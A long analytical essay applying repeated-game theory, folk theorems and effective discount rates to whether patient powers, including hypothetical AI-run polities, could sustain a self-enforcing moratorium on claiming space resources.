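# When patient, long-lived powers can sustain mutual restraint: the repeated-game conditions

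## Mutual restraint without an enforcer, and the game that models it

Repeated-game theory studies parties who face the same choice again and again and can respond to one another's past conduct. Economists and political scientists use it to explain how an agreement can hold when no court or government enforces it. The standard case is relations between states, but the theory applies to any set of powers, meaning actors strong enough that their breach of the agreement would matter to the others. Some future powers may be AI-run polities, meaning political communities in which AI systems make the main decisions, regardless of who set those systems' goals.

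Suppose three powers agree to leave the resources beyond Earth unclaimed while humanity decides what to do with them. Restraint means keeping to the agreement, and a breach means claiming resources early. A breach could bring a large advantage. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, and a country that dominated the solar system would dominate economically, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill adds that the first to grab these resources could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority without any military action. It is uncertain how large a lead that would take. If a country with 60% of world output could seize over 90% of the solar system, the race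 is close to winner-takes-all. Otherwise, seizing resources might only lock in a dominance that the country already had.

Existing rules fall well short of such an agreement. MacAskill notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Fifty countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for the peaceful use of lunar resources, but Russia and China have not, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

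### Why wait, and who would make everyone wait

The case for waiting comes largely from the long reflection, a proposal that MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes it as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. In Ord's account, humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It can then take its time, perhaps centuries, over questions such as how to govern a growing number of planets, as he told the interviewer Andy Fitch in 2020. MacAskill had earlier spoken of ten billion people working on such questions for 10,000 years before anyone moved to the stars, in an interview reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). Supporters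 argue that people have often been confident of moral views that later generations found abominable, such as Aristotle's on slavery, which is MacAskill's example. They think the present generation is probably making mistakes of the same size, and that settling the universe could make them permanent. A delay of 10,000 years would take up almost none of a future lasting billions of years.

Anyone able to launch early could end the wait for everybody, though. A commenter under MichaelA's collection suggested that a totalitarian world government could prevent this, but doubted that the proposal's supporters had that in mind. In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias that small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that would cost far too much to reverse. Preventing irreversible change for centuries, he concluded, would therefore take coordination intrusive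 enough to count as world government. Such a regime might also never end, because people would get used to it and a small group might be able to veto ending it. Ord shares part of this worry. In a passage Hanson quotes, Ord warns that a world with a single point of control could bring global totalitarianism or lock in bad values, and prefers the bare minimum of binding international constraints.

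Restraint among several powers is one way to get by with that minimum. No body above the powers enforces the agreement, but it is self-enforcing if each power waits because it expects to do worse by starting. It would also restrict much less than the regime Hanson attacks, which would halt practically all irreversible change. Hanson concedes that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times. Claiming asteroids looks like such an area, although a ban that ran for centuries would be hard to call limited in time.

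Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) is one proposal for an enforcer. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, which would stop the resulting colony from seizing what belongs to others or doing anything that could destroy its neighbours. But the powers would have to agree on the design and hold back launches until it is ready, and until then they would have only each other's self-interest to rely on.

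### One round

Game theorists reduce such a case to its stage game, a single round of choices and payoffs. Two powers, A and B, are enough to show the logic. Each chooses restraint or breach without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps restraint | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaches** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

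Mutual breach leaves rivals worse off than mutual restraint because a race wastes part of the prize. In the worst case in the nightwatchman essay, rivals burn a good share of the resources they are competing for in order to push more probes closer to the speed of light. The essay also says that nobody knows how large this waste would be.

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 5 by claiming. If B claims, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by claiming. Claiming is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both claim and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by waiting. Promising beforehand to wait doesn't change the outcome, because it doesn't change the payoffs. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round the only solution for players who care only about their own payoffs is that both claim.

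The result depends on the order of the four payoffs, and some would order them differently for space. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that clear, medium-sized property rights tend to perform best, even when the rule is that whoever seizes a resource keeps it. They say early owners need not stay dominant, because trade moves resources to those who can use them best. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous head starts, for example, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. They also think the long reflection risks illiberalism in practice. A power that accepted all this might rather have everyone claim resources than have everyone wait. It would then have no reason to join the agreement, however patient it was. The dilemma exists only for powers that think a general scramble would be wasteful or premature.

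### The same game repeated

Now let A and B face this choice in every period, with no fixed end. A period is the time from a breach until the others have detected it and responded, so its length varies with the setting. The nightwatchman essay gives the example of a bargain between someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy, where news of cheating takes two million years to arrive and the cheat profits until it does.

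Payoffs that come later usually count for less. The discount factor, written δ (delta), is the weight between 0 and 1 that a power gives to a payoff one period later. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 now if it comes in the next period and 2.43 if it comes in the period after that. A power may discount because it prefers to have things early or because the game might end before the payoff comes, and δ can cover both reasons.

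Suppose both powers follow a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: keep restraint until the first detected breach, then breach for ever after. If A keeps restraint, it receives 3 in every period, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1−δ).

If A breaches now, it receives 5 once. B then breaches for ever, A's best reply is to do the same, and A gets 1 in every later period:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1−δ).

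Restraint is self-enforcing when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ) gives

3 ≥ 5(1−δ) + δ.

The right-hand side equals 5 − 4δ, so the condition becomes 4δ ≥ 2, or

δ ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

This value is the critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which restraint is self-enforcing under these payoffs and this strategy. The numerator is the immediate gain from a breach, and the denominator is how far the breacher's payoff falls when punishment starts. At δ = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and a breach about 5.7, so A breaches. At δ = 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and a breach 6.5, so A does not. Waiting before breaching does not help A, because the comparison is the same in every period.

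The threat must also be believable. Grim trigger makes it so, because once both powers expect permanent breach, a power that returned to restraint alone would get 0 instead of 1. For the same reason, two powers that start out expecting breach from each other can stay in mutual breach however patient they are. A δ above 0.5 makes lasting restraint possible but not certain, and general results on repeated games, called folk theorems, show that many other outcomes become possible too.

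If a period lasts a year, a power falls below the 0.5 threshold only if it gives next year's payoffs less than half the weight of this year's. Most human governments would presumably meet that threshold. It rises with the temptation to breach. If the payoff from a lone breach were 21 instead of 5, the critical discount factor would be (21−3)/(21−1) = 0.9. A longer period makes any given threshold harder to meet, because the punishment starts later and δ is lower. Unusual patience therefore matters most where the gain from a breach is large or detection is slow, and both may be true in space.

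### From prisoners to states

In October 1985 the journal *World Politics* published a symposium that applied this reasoning to relations between states. Its cases included arms races, trade wars and the origins of the First World War. In his introduction, *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye used "anarchy" to mean only that no central authority stands above states. He traced cooperation under this condition to three features of a situation: the payoffs, the "shadow of the future" (the prospect of dealing with each other again) and the number of actors.

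Oye's first advice on payoffs was to check that the dilemma is real. When two states fail to cooperate, the most likely explanation is that at least one of them prefers mutual breach to mutual restraint, which Oye calls Deadlock. A power convinced by Goldstein and Salib would have this preference. If mutual restraint does benefit everyone, the game may be a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken. In a Stag Hunt, each power prefers mutual restraint even to breaching alone, so restraint fails only when the powers doubt each other. In Chicken, mutual breach is worse for a power than holding back while the other breaches, as it might be if a scramble for space led to war.

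The parameter δ represents the shadow of the future. Oye counts a situation as repeated only if states expect to keep dealing with each other, one round does not greatly change the payoffs of the next, and governments give the future enough weight. International politics nearly always meets the first condition, but the second is much stricter. When attackers have the advantage, a surprise attack resembles a single round because it changes what the victim can do afterwards. A large enough seizure of space resources might do the same. On the third condition, Oye observes that leaders in their final term probably discount the future more than leaders who are seeking re-election or sure of it.

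Oye also addresses the standard objection that an agreement unravels if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to keep restraint in that round, so nobody has a reason to keep it in the round before, and so on back to the start. Oye replies that governments do not generally know when the last round will come. But a pause in claiming space resources is supposed to end at some point. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring them, and the objection would apply in full if the ban had a fixed expiry date and a free-for-all was due to follow. A ban that the powers renew from time to time avoids a known last round. A fixed date might also work if what follows is a division of resources that each power values and would forfeit by claiming resources early.

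Oye holds that cooperation gets harder as the number of actors grows, which is one reason to be careful about applying a result for two powers to three.

Oye's essay adds that a state can carry out a strategy like grim trigger only if it can recognise a breach and has enough control over itself to respond. States often lack that control. For example, arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has cancelled its own. In the symposium's concluding essay, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Axelrod and Keohane accept that the three features explain a considerable part of cooperation and discord but give more attention to the setting. They argue that whether answering in kind works depends on how issues are linked and on the institutions within which states negotiate, and that perceptions are "always significant and often decisive". The inequality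 above leaves out these factors and assumes that both powers see the same payoffs and agree on what counts as a breach.

MacAskill applies the same model to the United States and China. Secretly racing ahead in AI development would be tempting in a single round, but each country would find it very hard to hide this from the other, so he thinks they "really face an iterated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is much easier to achieve". One measure he has in mind is an agreement not to seize unclaimed space resources in the near term.

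Those are still human states, with elections, successions and factions. An AI-run polity might have none of these. If its decision-makers did not age or leave office and its goals stayed the same, it could give distant payoffs nearly full weight, and it might also watch its rivals more closely and respond to them more consistently. The inequality suggests that such polities would meet the conditions for self-enforcing restraint more easily than human states do, at least where patience is what is missing. Oye's account of Chicken gives a reason for doubt, because repetition in that game can make cooperation less likely. A player may refuse to yield now to make the other yield later, and a reputation for never yielding is worth most to a player that expects to be around long.

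## What the folk theorems prove

In the two-power game of restraint and breach, grim trigger makes restraint self-enforcing once δ reaches 0.5. Folk theorems extend this kind of result to repeated games in general. The name dates from the 1950s, when several game theorists believed that rational players would cooperate if a game went on long enough, but nobody had proved it. Robert Aumann gave the first precise statement and proof in 1959, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005). Relations between states were an early motive for this work. Aumann and Shapley wrote *Long-term competition*, which circulated from 1976 and was published in 1994, in response to interest in modelling "continuing international rivalry".

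The basic theorems assume an endlessly repeated game like the one between A and B, in which all powers have the same δ and no breach removes a rival. Each power sees everything the others have done, which game theorists call perfect monitoring. Theorists multiply the discounted sum of a power's payoffs by (1−δ) to get an average payoff per period, so steady restraint is worth 3 on average whatever δ is. Payoffs are feasible if the powers can reach them through a mixture of the stage game's outcomes, such as alternating between two of them.

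A power's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. B can hold A to 1 by breaching, but no lower, because A can always get at least 1 by breaching too. No power would accept an average payoff below its minmax payoff, so any agreement must give each power at least that much.

### Friedman's threat, and a harsher one

The simplest threat is the one that the economist James Friedman used. Suppose the stage game has an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone, and that it pays each power i an amount yᵢ. Take any feasible payoffs vᵢ that exceed yᵢ for every power. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that the powers can sustain vᵢ as average payoffs if δ is close enough to 1. They follow the agreed pattern until someone departs from it, and then play the one-shot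 equilibrium for ever. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium: each power's strategy is a best reply to the others' after every possible history, including histories in which someone has breached. If the pattern pays vᵢ in every period and Mᵢ is the most that power i can get in one period, the threat is sufficient when

vᵢ ≥ (1−δ)Mᵢ + δyᵢ, or δ ≥ (Mᵢ − vᵢ)/(Mᵢ − yᵢ).

With M = 5, v = 3 and y = 1, this gives 0.5 again.

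In other games Friedman's threat is too mild. Aumann's Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), describes a game in which Rowena chooses each year between an even division, 10 each for herself and Colin, and a greedy one, 100 for her and 1 for him. At the same time Colin either accepts or cancels the division, and cancelling leaves both with nothing. In a single round Rowena is greedy and Colin accepts, so returning to that outcome would not punish her. Colin has to threaten something worse, such as cancelling every division for ever once she has been greedy, which holds her to her minmax payoff of 0. Dividing evenly every year is then worth 10/(1−δ) to her and being greedy is worth 100, so she divides evenly if δ is at least 0.9.

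But this punishment hurts Colin too. Once Rowena has been greedy, he gets 0 a year by cancelling and could get 1 by accepting, so she may doubt that he would cancel.

In 1976 Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, solved this problem for players who do not discount future payoffs. They proved that such players can sustain any feasible payoffs above everyone's minmax payoff in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The others minmax an offender only long enough to wipe out the gain, then return to the agreed pattern. Anyone who fails to join in the punishment is punished next, and so is anyone who fails to punish that failure. Aumann sees the same chain when a policeman refuses a speeding driver's bribe for fear that the driver would report him. The driver would report him to avoid getting into trouble for keeping quiet.

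This chain can break when players discount. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give an example in which punishing hurts the punisher more than the target. Each punishment in the chain then has to be harsher, and therefore longer, than the last, but a player who discounts cares little about the later periods of a long punishment. In their example the chain fails at every δ below 1.

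Fudenberg and Maskin repaired the theorem for two players by having both punish at once. After any departure from the agreed pattern, each minmaxes the other for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to the pattern. A departure during the punishment restarts it. They used these strategies to prove that two players can sustain any feasible payoffs above both minmax payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1.

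Very patient powers don't need to threaten permanent hostility. In Aumann's game at δ = 0.99, ten years of punishment are enough. Rowena gains 90 from one greedy division, but then loses 10 a year for ten years, which has a present value of about 95. For Colin, ten years of nothing followed by 10 a year forever is worth about 904. If he accepted a greedy division in the first of those years, he would get 1 and the ten years would start again, which is worth about 896, so he does better to punish. In the game of restraint and breach, the joint punishment is mutual breach, and at δ = 0.99 two periods of it outweigh the gain from a breach.

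### Rewards for punishers when there are three or more powers

Two players can always minmax each other at the same time, but three may have no set of actions that holds all of them to their minmax payoffs at once. Fudenberg and Maskin found that the theorem can then fail. In their example, three players each choose one of two options, and each gets 1 if all three choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4 at any δ below 1.

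To see why, let w be the lowest average payoff that any such equilibrium gives. However the players randomise, at least two of them lean the same way or are evenly balanced, so the third can join them and get at least 1/4 in that period. What follows this departure cannot be worse than w. The departure is unprofitable only if

w ≥ (1−δ)/4 + δw,

which simplifies to w ≥ 1/4. Harsher punishments are impossible because the three always receive the same payoff. Whoever punishes another suffers just as much, and nobody can reward the punishers without rewarding the offender.

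Fudenberg and Maskin therefore added a condition called full dimensionality. With n players, the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax point must have n dimensions, so that it is possible to raise or lower one player's payoff without moving all the others in step. Under this condition their theorem holds for any number of players. The proof has three phases:

1. The players follow the agreed pattern.
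2. If one of them departs from it, the others minmax the offender for long enough to wipe out the gain.
3. All then move permanently to a new pattern, in which the offender gets somewhat less than before and each of the others gets a small bonus compared with what it would receive as the offender.

A player who shirks in the second or third phase becomes the new offender and loses the bonus. Punishing may greatly reduce a player's payoff, but only for a limited time, while the bonus lasts forever. At δ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 per period is worth 10 today, and this value grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

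Full dimensionality is sufficient but stricter than necessary, and Abreu, Dutta and Smith later came close to describing exactly which games the theorem holds for, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Powers that divide the resources of space should meet the condition easily, because they can shift shares from one to another. The condition would fail for powers whose interests coincided completely, but they would have little need to threaten each other.

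### What two very patient powers can sustain

At δ = 0.99 the two powers can sustain restraint by a wide margin, because keeping it is worth 300 to each, while breaching it, followed by permanent mutual breach, is worth 104. They can also sustain very different arrangements. In the table, any departure from an arrangement leads to permanent mutual breach.

| Arrangement | A's average | B's average | The most B can average by departing |
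|---|---|---|---|
| Both always keep restraint | 3 | 3 | 1.04 |
| Both always breach | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| B always keeps restraint, A breaches every second period | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.04 |

In the third arrangement, A regularly exploits B, and B tolerates it because the alternative is worse. This arrangement requires a δ of about 0.84, whereas steady restraint requires only 0.5. At δ = 0.6, for example, B would do better to breach in a period when A was showing restraint, and no available threat could deter it. Greater patience therefore makes more exploitation sustainable as well as more cooperation. As δ approaches 1, A can breach in nearly two-thirds of all periods before B's average payoff falls to its minmax of 1.

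Even this bound disappears over any finite period. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, proved that any finite sequence of actions can belong to a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough and either full dimensionality or a similar condition holds. For example, an equilibrium can begin with five years of erratic breaches by both sides and continue with mutual restraint forever after. An observer who watched two patient powers for a century could not use the theory to rule out anything they did. Rasmusen concludes that anyone who explains behaviour with such a model must also explain why the players chose that equilibrium over the many others.

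The folk theorems therefore show that lasting restraint is possible among patient powers, but not that it is likely. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* that economists who apply the theorems sometimes implicitly assume that players will find a cooperative equilibrium where one exists. Sorin (2023) writes in *Aumann and Game Theory* that ensuring cooperation is "an altogether different requirement" from enabling it. He and Aumann proved in 1989 that cooperation can be ensured, but only for two players with common interests and limited recall, each slightly unsure what kind of player the other was, and rival powers do not meet those conditions. An AI-run polity with a δ of 0.99 would still need some reason to expect restraint from the others, such as a treaty, a precedent or an obvious stopping point.

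### A known last period

If everyone knows that this game has 10,000 periods, the only equilibrium outcome is mutual breach in all 10,000, even for powers that do not discount future payoffs. This follows by backward induction, because neither power has a reason to show restraint in the last period, so neither has a reason to in the period before it, and so on back to the first.

Restraint need not unravel when the end is uncertain. Rasmusen compares a game of exactly eight periods with one that lasts eight on average because it may stop after any period. After seven periods, the first game has one period left, while the second, if still going, can expect another eight. If the powers discount only because of this one-in-eight chance of ending, δ is 7/8, well above 0.5. Adding a final date, however distant, would bring the unravelling back. The chance of ending also has to stay low. If it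 rises towards certainty over time, as a person's risk of death does, the folk theorem no longer applies. A polity whose risk of collapse did not rise with age would avoid that problem.

Players can sustain restraint in a game with a known end if the stage game has a better and a worse equilibrium. The economist Debraj Ray gives an example in his lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006). Two players meet twice. They get 4 each if both cooperate, but either can get 5 by cheating while the other cooperates. The one-shot game also has two equilibria, one paying 3 each and the other 1 each. The players cooperate in the first round, then play the better equilibrium if both complied and the worse one if either cheated. Cheating gains 1 now and loses 2 later, so cooperation holds in the first round if δ is at least 0.5. A space ban with a fixed expiry date could work this way only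 if the division that rewards compliance and the scramble that punishes a breach were both equilibria in their own right.

A little doubt about the other side can also stop the unravelling. Suppose each power thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is irrationally committed to grim trigger, and neither discounts future payoffs. A power that keeps restraint risks a single payoff of 0, but if the other is committed, it earns 3 a period until the end. Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for this case, applied to the payoffs here, shows that restraint is worthwhile whenever at least 250 periods remain. In a 10,000-year moratorium with yearly periods, restraint could last for all but roughly the final 250 years. But this result is no better at singling out restraint, because other kinds of doubt support other outcomes. The doubt also has to last, and two AI-run polities would lose it if they could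 inspect each other's goals and found only ordinary self-interest.

### No discounting at all

A perfectly patient power, with δ = 1, would not be the ideal partner. At δ = 1 the sum of an endless stream of payoffs is generally infinite, so theorists have to compare streams in some other way. Aumann and Shapley used the long-run average per period, which makes any finite gain or loss negligible. A million periods of war followed by restraint for ever has the same average, 3, as restraint from the start. If the benefits of a breach and the punishment for it both eventually end, a perfectly patient power is therefore indifferent between breach and restraint, and any consideration outside the model could tip it towards a breach.

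Rubinstein also used the overtaking criterion, which ranks one stream above another if its running total is ahead from some period onwards. Under this criterion, a single breach counts as a gain of 2, and two periods of mutual breach, which cost 4, deter it. But a permanent gain still outweighs any finite loss. A power that could permanently raise its average from 3 to 3.01 would accept a war of any finite length to do so.

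These are limiting cases, and the results can differ when δ is just below 1. In the three-player example, players who do not discount can sustain average payoffs close to 0, but with any δ below 1 the average cannot fall below 1/4. Any power that might be destroyed has reason to discount a little, so Fudenberg and Maskin's theorems are the better guide to what actual powers could do.

### When both sides would rather forgive

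Subgame perfection rules out threats that a single power would not carry out, but it allows threats that both sides would prefer to drop together. Under grim trigger, a breach leaves both with 1 per period forever, although they could have 3. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin 1989) notes that the victim might propose to overlook the breach and go on cooperating. A power that expects such forgiveness has no reason to show restraint in the first place. Ray's two-round game has the same weakness, because after someone has cheated, both players prefer the equilibrium with a payoff of 3 to the one with a payoff of 1. Ray points out that the threat would work if the players could stop talking after agreeing on it, but powers that expect to deal with each other for centuries can hardly do that.

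Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation it can lead to is worse for both players than another it can lead to. Bernheim and Ray independently reached the same definition in 1989. Grim trigger fails this test, but restraint can pass it if the punishment benefits the victim. For example, after A breaches, A keeps restraint for one period while B breaches, and then both return to restraint. If A refuses, the punishment starts again.

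With the running payoffs and δ = 0.99, A gains 2 from the breach and loses 2.97 through the penance, so it does not breach. If it has breached anyway, accepting the penance is worth 297 and refusing it once is worth about 295, so it accepts. B gets 5 during the penance instead of 3, so it would reject any proposal to skip it. In space, a power that had claimed an asteroid too early would have to stand aside while its rival claimed one. The offender has to cooperate in its own punishment, and it does so only because it values the restraint that follows.

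In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual restraint is renegotiation-proof at every δ at which it is sustainable at all, a result Farrell and Maskin credit to Eric van Damme. Renegotiation-proofness is more restrictive in other games. When two identical firms compete on price, for example, they can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets almost a third of it, since a firm with less could not be punished in a way that its rival would want to continue. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that almost all two-player games have at least one efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test when δ is close enough to 1.

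The standard is less convincing with three or more powers. Although their results carry over mathematically, Farrell and Maskin doubt that it is the right concept, because some players could renegotiate without the rest. If A broke an agreement with B and C, it could offer B a separate settlement, and B might then leave C to punish A alone.

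## The effective discount rate

The folk theorems take δ as given. For an actual power, δ depends on how much the power prefers to have things early, on the chances that its polity collapses, that its rulers lose office or that its values change, and on the length of a period. Time preference and the three risks all have yearly rates, and the sum of these rates, r, is the effective discount rate. If the other powers need Δ years to detect a breach and answer it, then

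δ = exp(−rΔ).

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, used these two quantities to model agreements between states. His two states receive payoffs continuously, discount them at rate r and can respond to a breach only after a lag of Δ. Under grim trigger, an agreement is enforceable if rΔ is small enough. With no lag, a breach would gain nothing. For the game of restraint and breach, with payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, rΔ can be at most 0.69, which is equivalent to δ ≥ 0.5. If a lone breach yields 21 instead of 5, the limit falls to about 0.11.

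A ruler who loses office at a rate of 20% a year has about an 18% chance of losing it within any twelve months. If rivals can answer a breach within one year, rΔ is 0.2 and δ is about 0.82. A polity that collapses at a rate of only 0.1% a year has the same rΔ and δ if its rivals need 200 years to detect a breach across interstellar distances and respond. Although the ruler can expect to last five years and the polity a thousand, the same temptations would lead both to breach.

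This equivalence assumes that the gain from a breach is proportional to how long it goes unanswered, so that 200 years of cheating bring 200 times as much as one year. If the gain is fixed, such as a single asteroid, the long-lived polity is a much safer partner. When punishment starts after Δ years and the offender then loses L every year, the present value of the loss is L·exp(−rΔ)/r, or about 4L for the ruler and 819L for the polity.

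### When the rates add up

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, worked out how time preference combines with the risk of not surviving to enjoy a payoff. If a decision-maker adds up payoffs over time and weighs risks by expected utility, the total discount rate at any moment is pure time preference plus the hazard, which is the rate at which the fatal event strikes those who have survived so far. Someone who observes only the decision-maker's choices cannot tell the two apart. If the hazard changes during a period of length Δ, its accumulated total over the period replaces the hazard multiplied by Δ.

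Simple addition also requires that each event counts only once. A revolution that destroys a polity also removes its rulers, and counting it twice would make r too high. Each event must also make all later payoffs worthless to the power, which is often untrue of a change of rulers or values. Large yearly probabilities need converting into rates first, as with the ruler's 18%, which becomes a rate of 20%. For small probabilities the difference hardly matters. Rasmusen divides the chance that the game continues by one plus the rate of time preference. With a 1% chance of ending and 0.5% time preference, this gives a discount factor of 0.985, the same as exp(−0.015) to three decimals.

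Those figures come from HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which guides British officials in appraising public projects. It sets pure time preference at 0.5% a year and adds 1.0% for catastrophic risk. The full rate of 3.5% also includes 2.0% because the Treasury expects people to be richer in future. Freeman and Groom (2026) say in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, that the 1.0% mixes existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that projects become obsolete, in unspecified quantities. It is therefore not an estimate of how likely the British state is to collapse. Freeman and Groom would keep the number but justify it as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy.

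### Response time and the speed of light

Light takes about four hours to reach Neptune, so within the solar system Δ consists almost entirely of the time powers need to notice a breach, agree on what happened and act. Between stars, Δ is at least the time light takes to travel both ways, because news of a breach must arrive before a response can be sent back. That minimum is about 8.5 years for a power at the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, and 200 years for a rival 100 light years away, as in the example above.

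The table shows δ at these response times for the ruler, for a power with the Treasury's combined 1.5%, and for the long-lived polity.

| Effective rate r | Δ = 1 year | Δ = 8.5 years | Δ = 200 years | Longest Δ with δ ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.18 | almost 0 | 3.5 years |
| 1.5% | 0.985 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 46 years |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 693 years |

With a response time of one year, all three are patient enough for restraint in the basic game, but at 200 years only the last one is. Even that polity could not sustain a bargain with a power in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, because this would require an r below about one in 3.6 million a year, or half that if the punishment also had to travel back.

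A power could shorten Δ by stationing observers near its rival and authorizing them to retaliate. It would then have to trust distant agents for centuries, and their values might drift too.

### Whose collapse, and whose drift

A catastrophe that destroys every power ends the game for all of them, so its rate counts in every power's r. If only A collapses, B survives and may gain by taking over what A leaves behind, but A's fragility still weakens B's reason for restraint. Suppose B's payoff after A's collapse is the same whether or not B has breached. That payoff then doesn't affect B's choice, and by breaching B risks only the benefits of cooperation while A exists. A's hazard therefore counts in B's r just as B's own does. A polity with a 0.1% annual hazard of collapse has an effective rate of about 20% towards a partner with a 20% annual hazard, so its own long life does little to sustain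 that agreement.

If A's successor honours the agreement, A's collapse does not end it and should not count towards the discount rate. But if breaching early would leave B better placed to take over A's share, the prospect of A's collapse gives B a further temptation to breach.

The effect of value drift also depends on whose values change. Drift among B's own successors lowers the weight that B's present rulers give to later payoffs. Suppose successors with other aims take over at a rate of 20% a year and the present rulers value those successors' payoffs at half their own. The effective rate starts at 10%, because a takeover removes only half the value of later payoffs. It then falls, since the weight never drops below one half. Payoffs ten years away have a weight of 0.57, compared with 0.37 at a constant 10%. An AI-run polity that could copy its goals unchanged into its successors would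 remove this part of r, though whether anyone can preserve an AI's goals that well is an empirical question.

Drift in the partner makes its restraint less likely to last. Suppose that in each period A has a chance q of changing so that it breaches from then on, and B learns of the change only from the breach. Under grim trigger, B keeps restraint if

δ ≥ (2−q)/(4(1−q)²).

Without drift, B's discount factor must be at least 0.5 for restraint to hold. If q, the chance that A drifts and abandons restraint in a given period, is 10%, this threshold rises to 0.59. It rises to 0.70 if q is 20%, and if q is above about 36%, no amount of patience is enough. A 20% chance that A collapses and the game ends would raise the threshold only to 0.625. Drift raises it more because B is still keeping restraint when A turns, and so gets a payoff of 0 in that period.

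### Hazards that depend on conduct

So far we have assumed that the powers' actions do not affect the hazards. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) discusses games in which players' actions do affect them. For example, a challenger that enters a market may drive out the established firm, and a successful attack on a currency may topple the central bank that defends it. Players who realise this may change their behaviour. In such games δ depends partly on what the players do, so a power may have one δ under restraint and another after a breach.

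A risk of war that comes with mutual breach can help sustain restraint. In the version where a lone breach yields 21, with δ at 0.88, restraint is worth 25 and a breach about 28, so A breaches. If mutual breach carried a risk of ruinous war that lowered δ to 0.7, a breach would be worth about 23 and A would keep restraint.

The effect can also go the other way. In the original game, suppose A is vulnerable and has a δ of 0.9, but would be safe enough for a δ of 0.99 once it had claimed resources in space. Restraint is worth 30 to A. A breach is worth 104, even with permanent mutual breach to follow, because A would live much longer to collect its 1 per period. A therefore breaches even though its δ under restraint is well above 0.5. A power that puts survival first could be a dangerous partner if expansion is the way to survive.

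### When nobody knows the hazard

No one knows the yearly chance that a new kind of polity will collapse. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, studied the similar problem of valuing distant benefits when future interest rates are uncertain. He showed that one should average the discount factors that the possible rates imply, not the rates themselves. The effective rate then falls as the horizon lengthens and approaches the lowest rate considered possible.

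The same arithmetic applies to hazards. Suppose a polity's hazard is constant but equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% a year. The effective rate is 1.05% at the start, 0.35% after a century and 0.14% after two. The rate falls because a polity with the 2% hazard has probably collapsed by then, so that case contributes little to the value of distant payoffs. With a response time of 200 years, the average discount factor for the first period is 0.42, whereas discounting at the average rate of 1.05% would give 0.12.

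The polity would keep restraint even though its initial δ of 0.42 is below the threshold of 0.5. If it survives the first 200 years, it probably has the low hazard, and its δ for the next period is about 0.80. Over the whole future, restraint is worth more (9.8) than a breach (7.3).

Uncertainty about the hazard rate can slow the decline further. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* reproduces Sozou's result that if beliefs about the hazard rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, a payoff t years away has a weight of exactly 1/(1+kt). If k is 1% a year, payoffs at the end of a 10,000-year moratorium keep about 1% of their weight, whereas a known hazard of 1% a year would leave practically nothing.

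The Treasury's rate falls from 3.5% to 3.0% after 30 years and to 2.5% after 75, because its components are uncertain. Freeman and Groom support declining rates but warn that valuations over very long horizons are extremely sensitive to the rate. They recommend explicit welfare analysis beyond 125 years. Interstellar agreements would be far more sensitive. Over 2,000 years, an annual hazard of 0.1% gives a weight of 0.14, while 0.2% gives 0.02. Probably no one could tell those two hazards apart in advance.

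### Treaties between governments that change their minds

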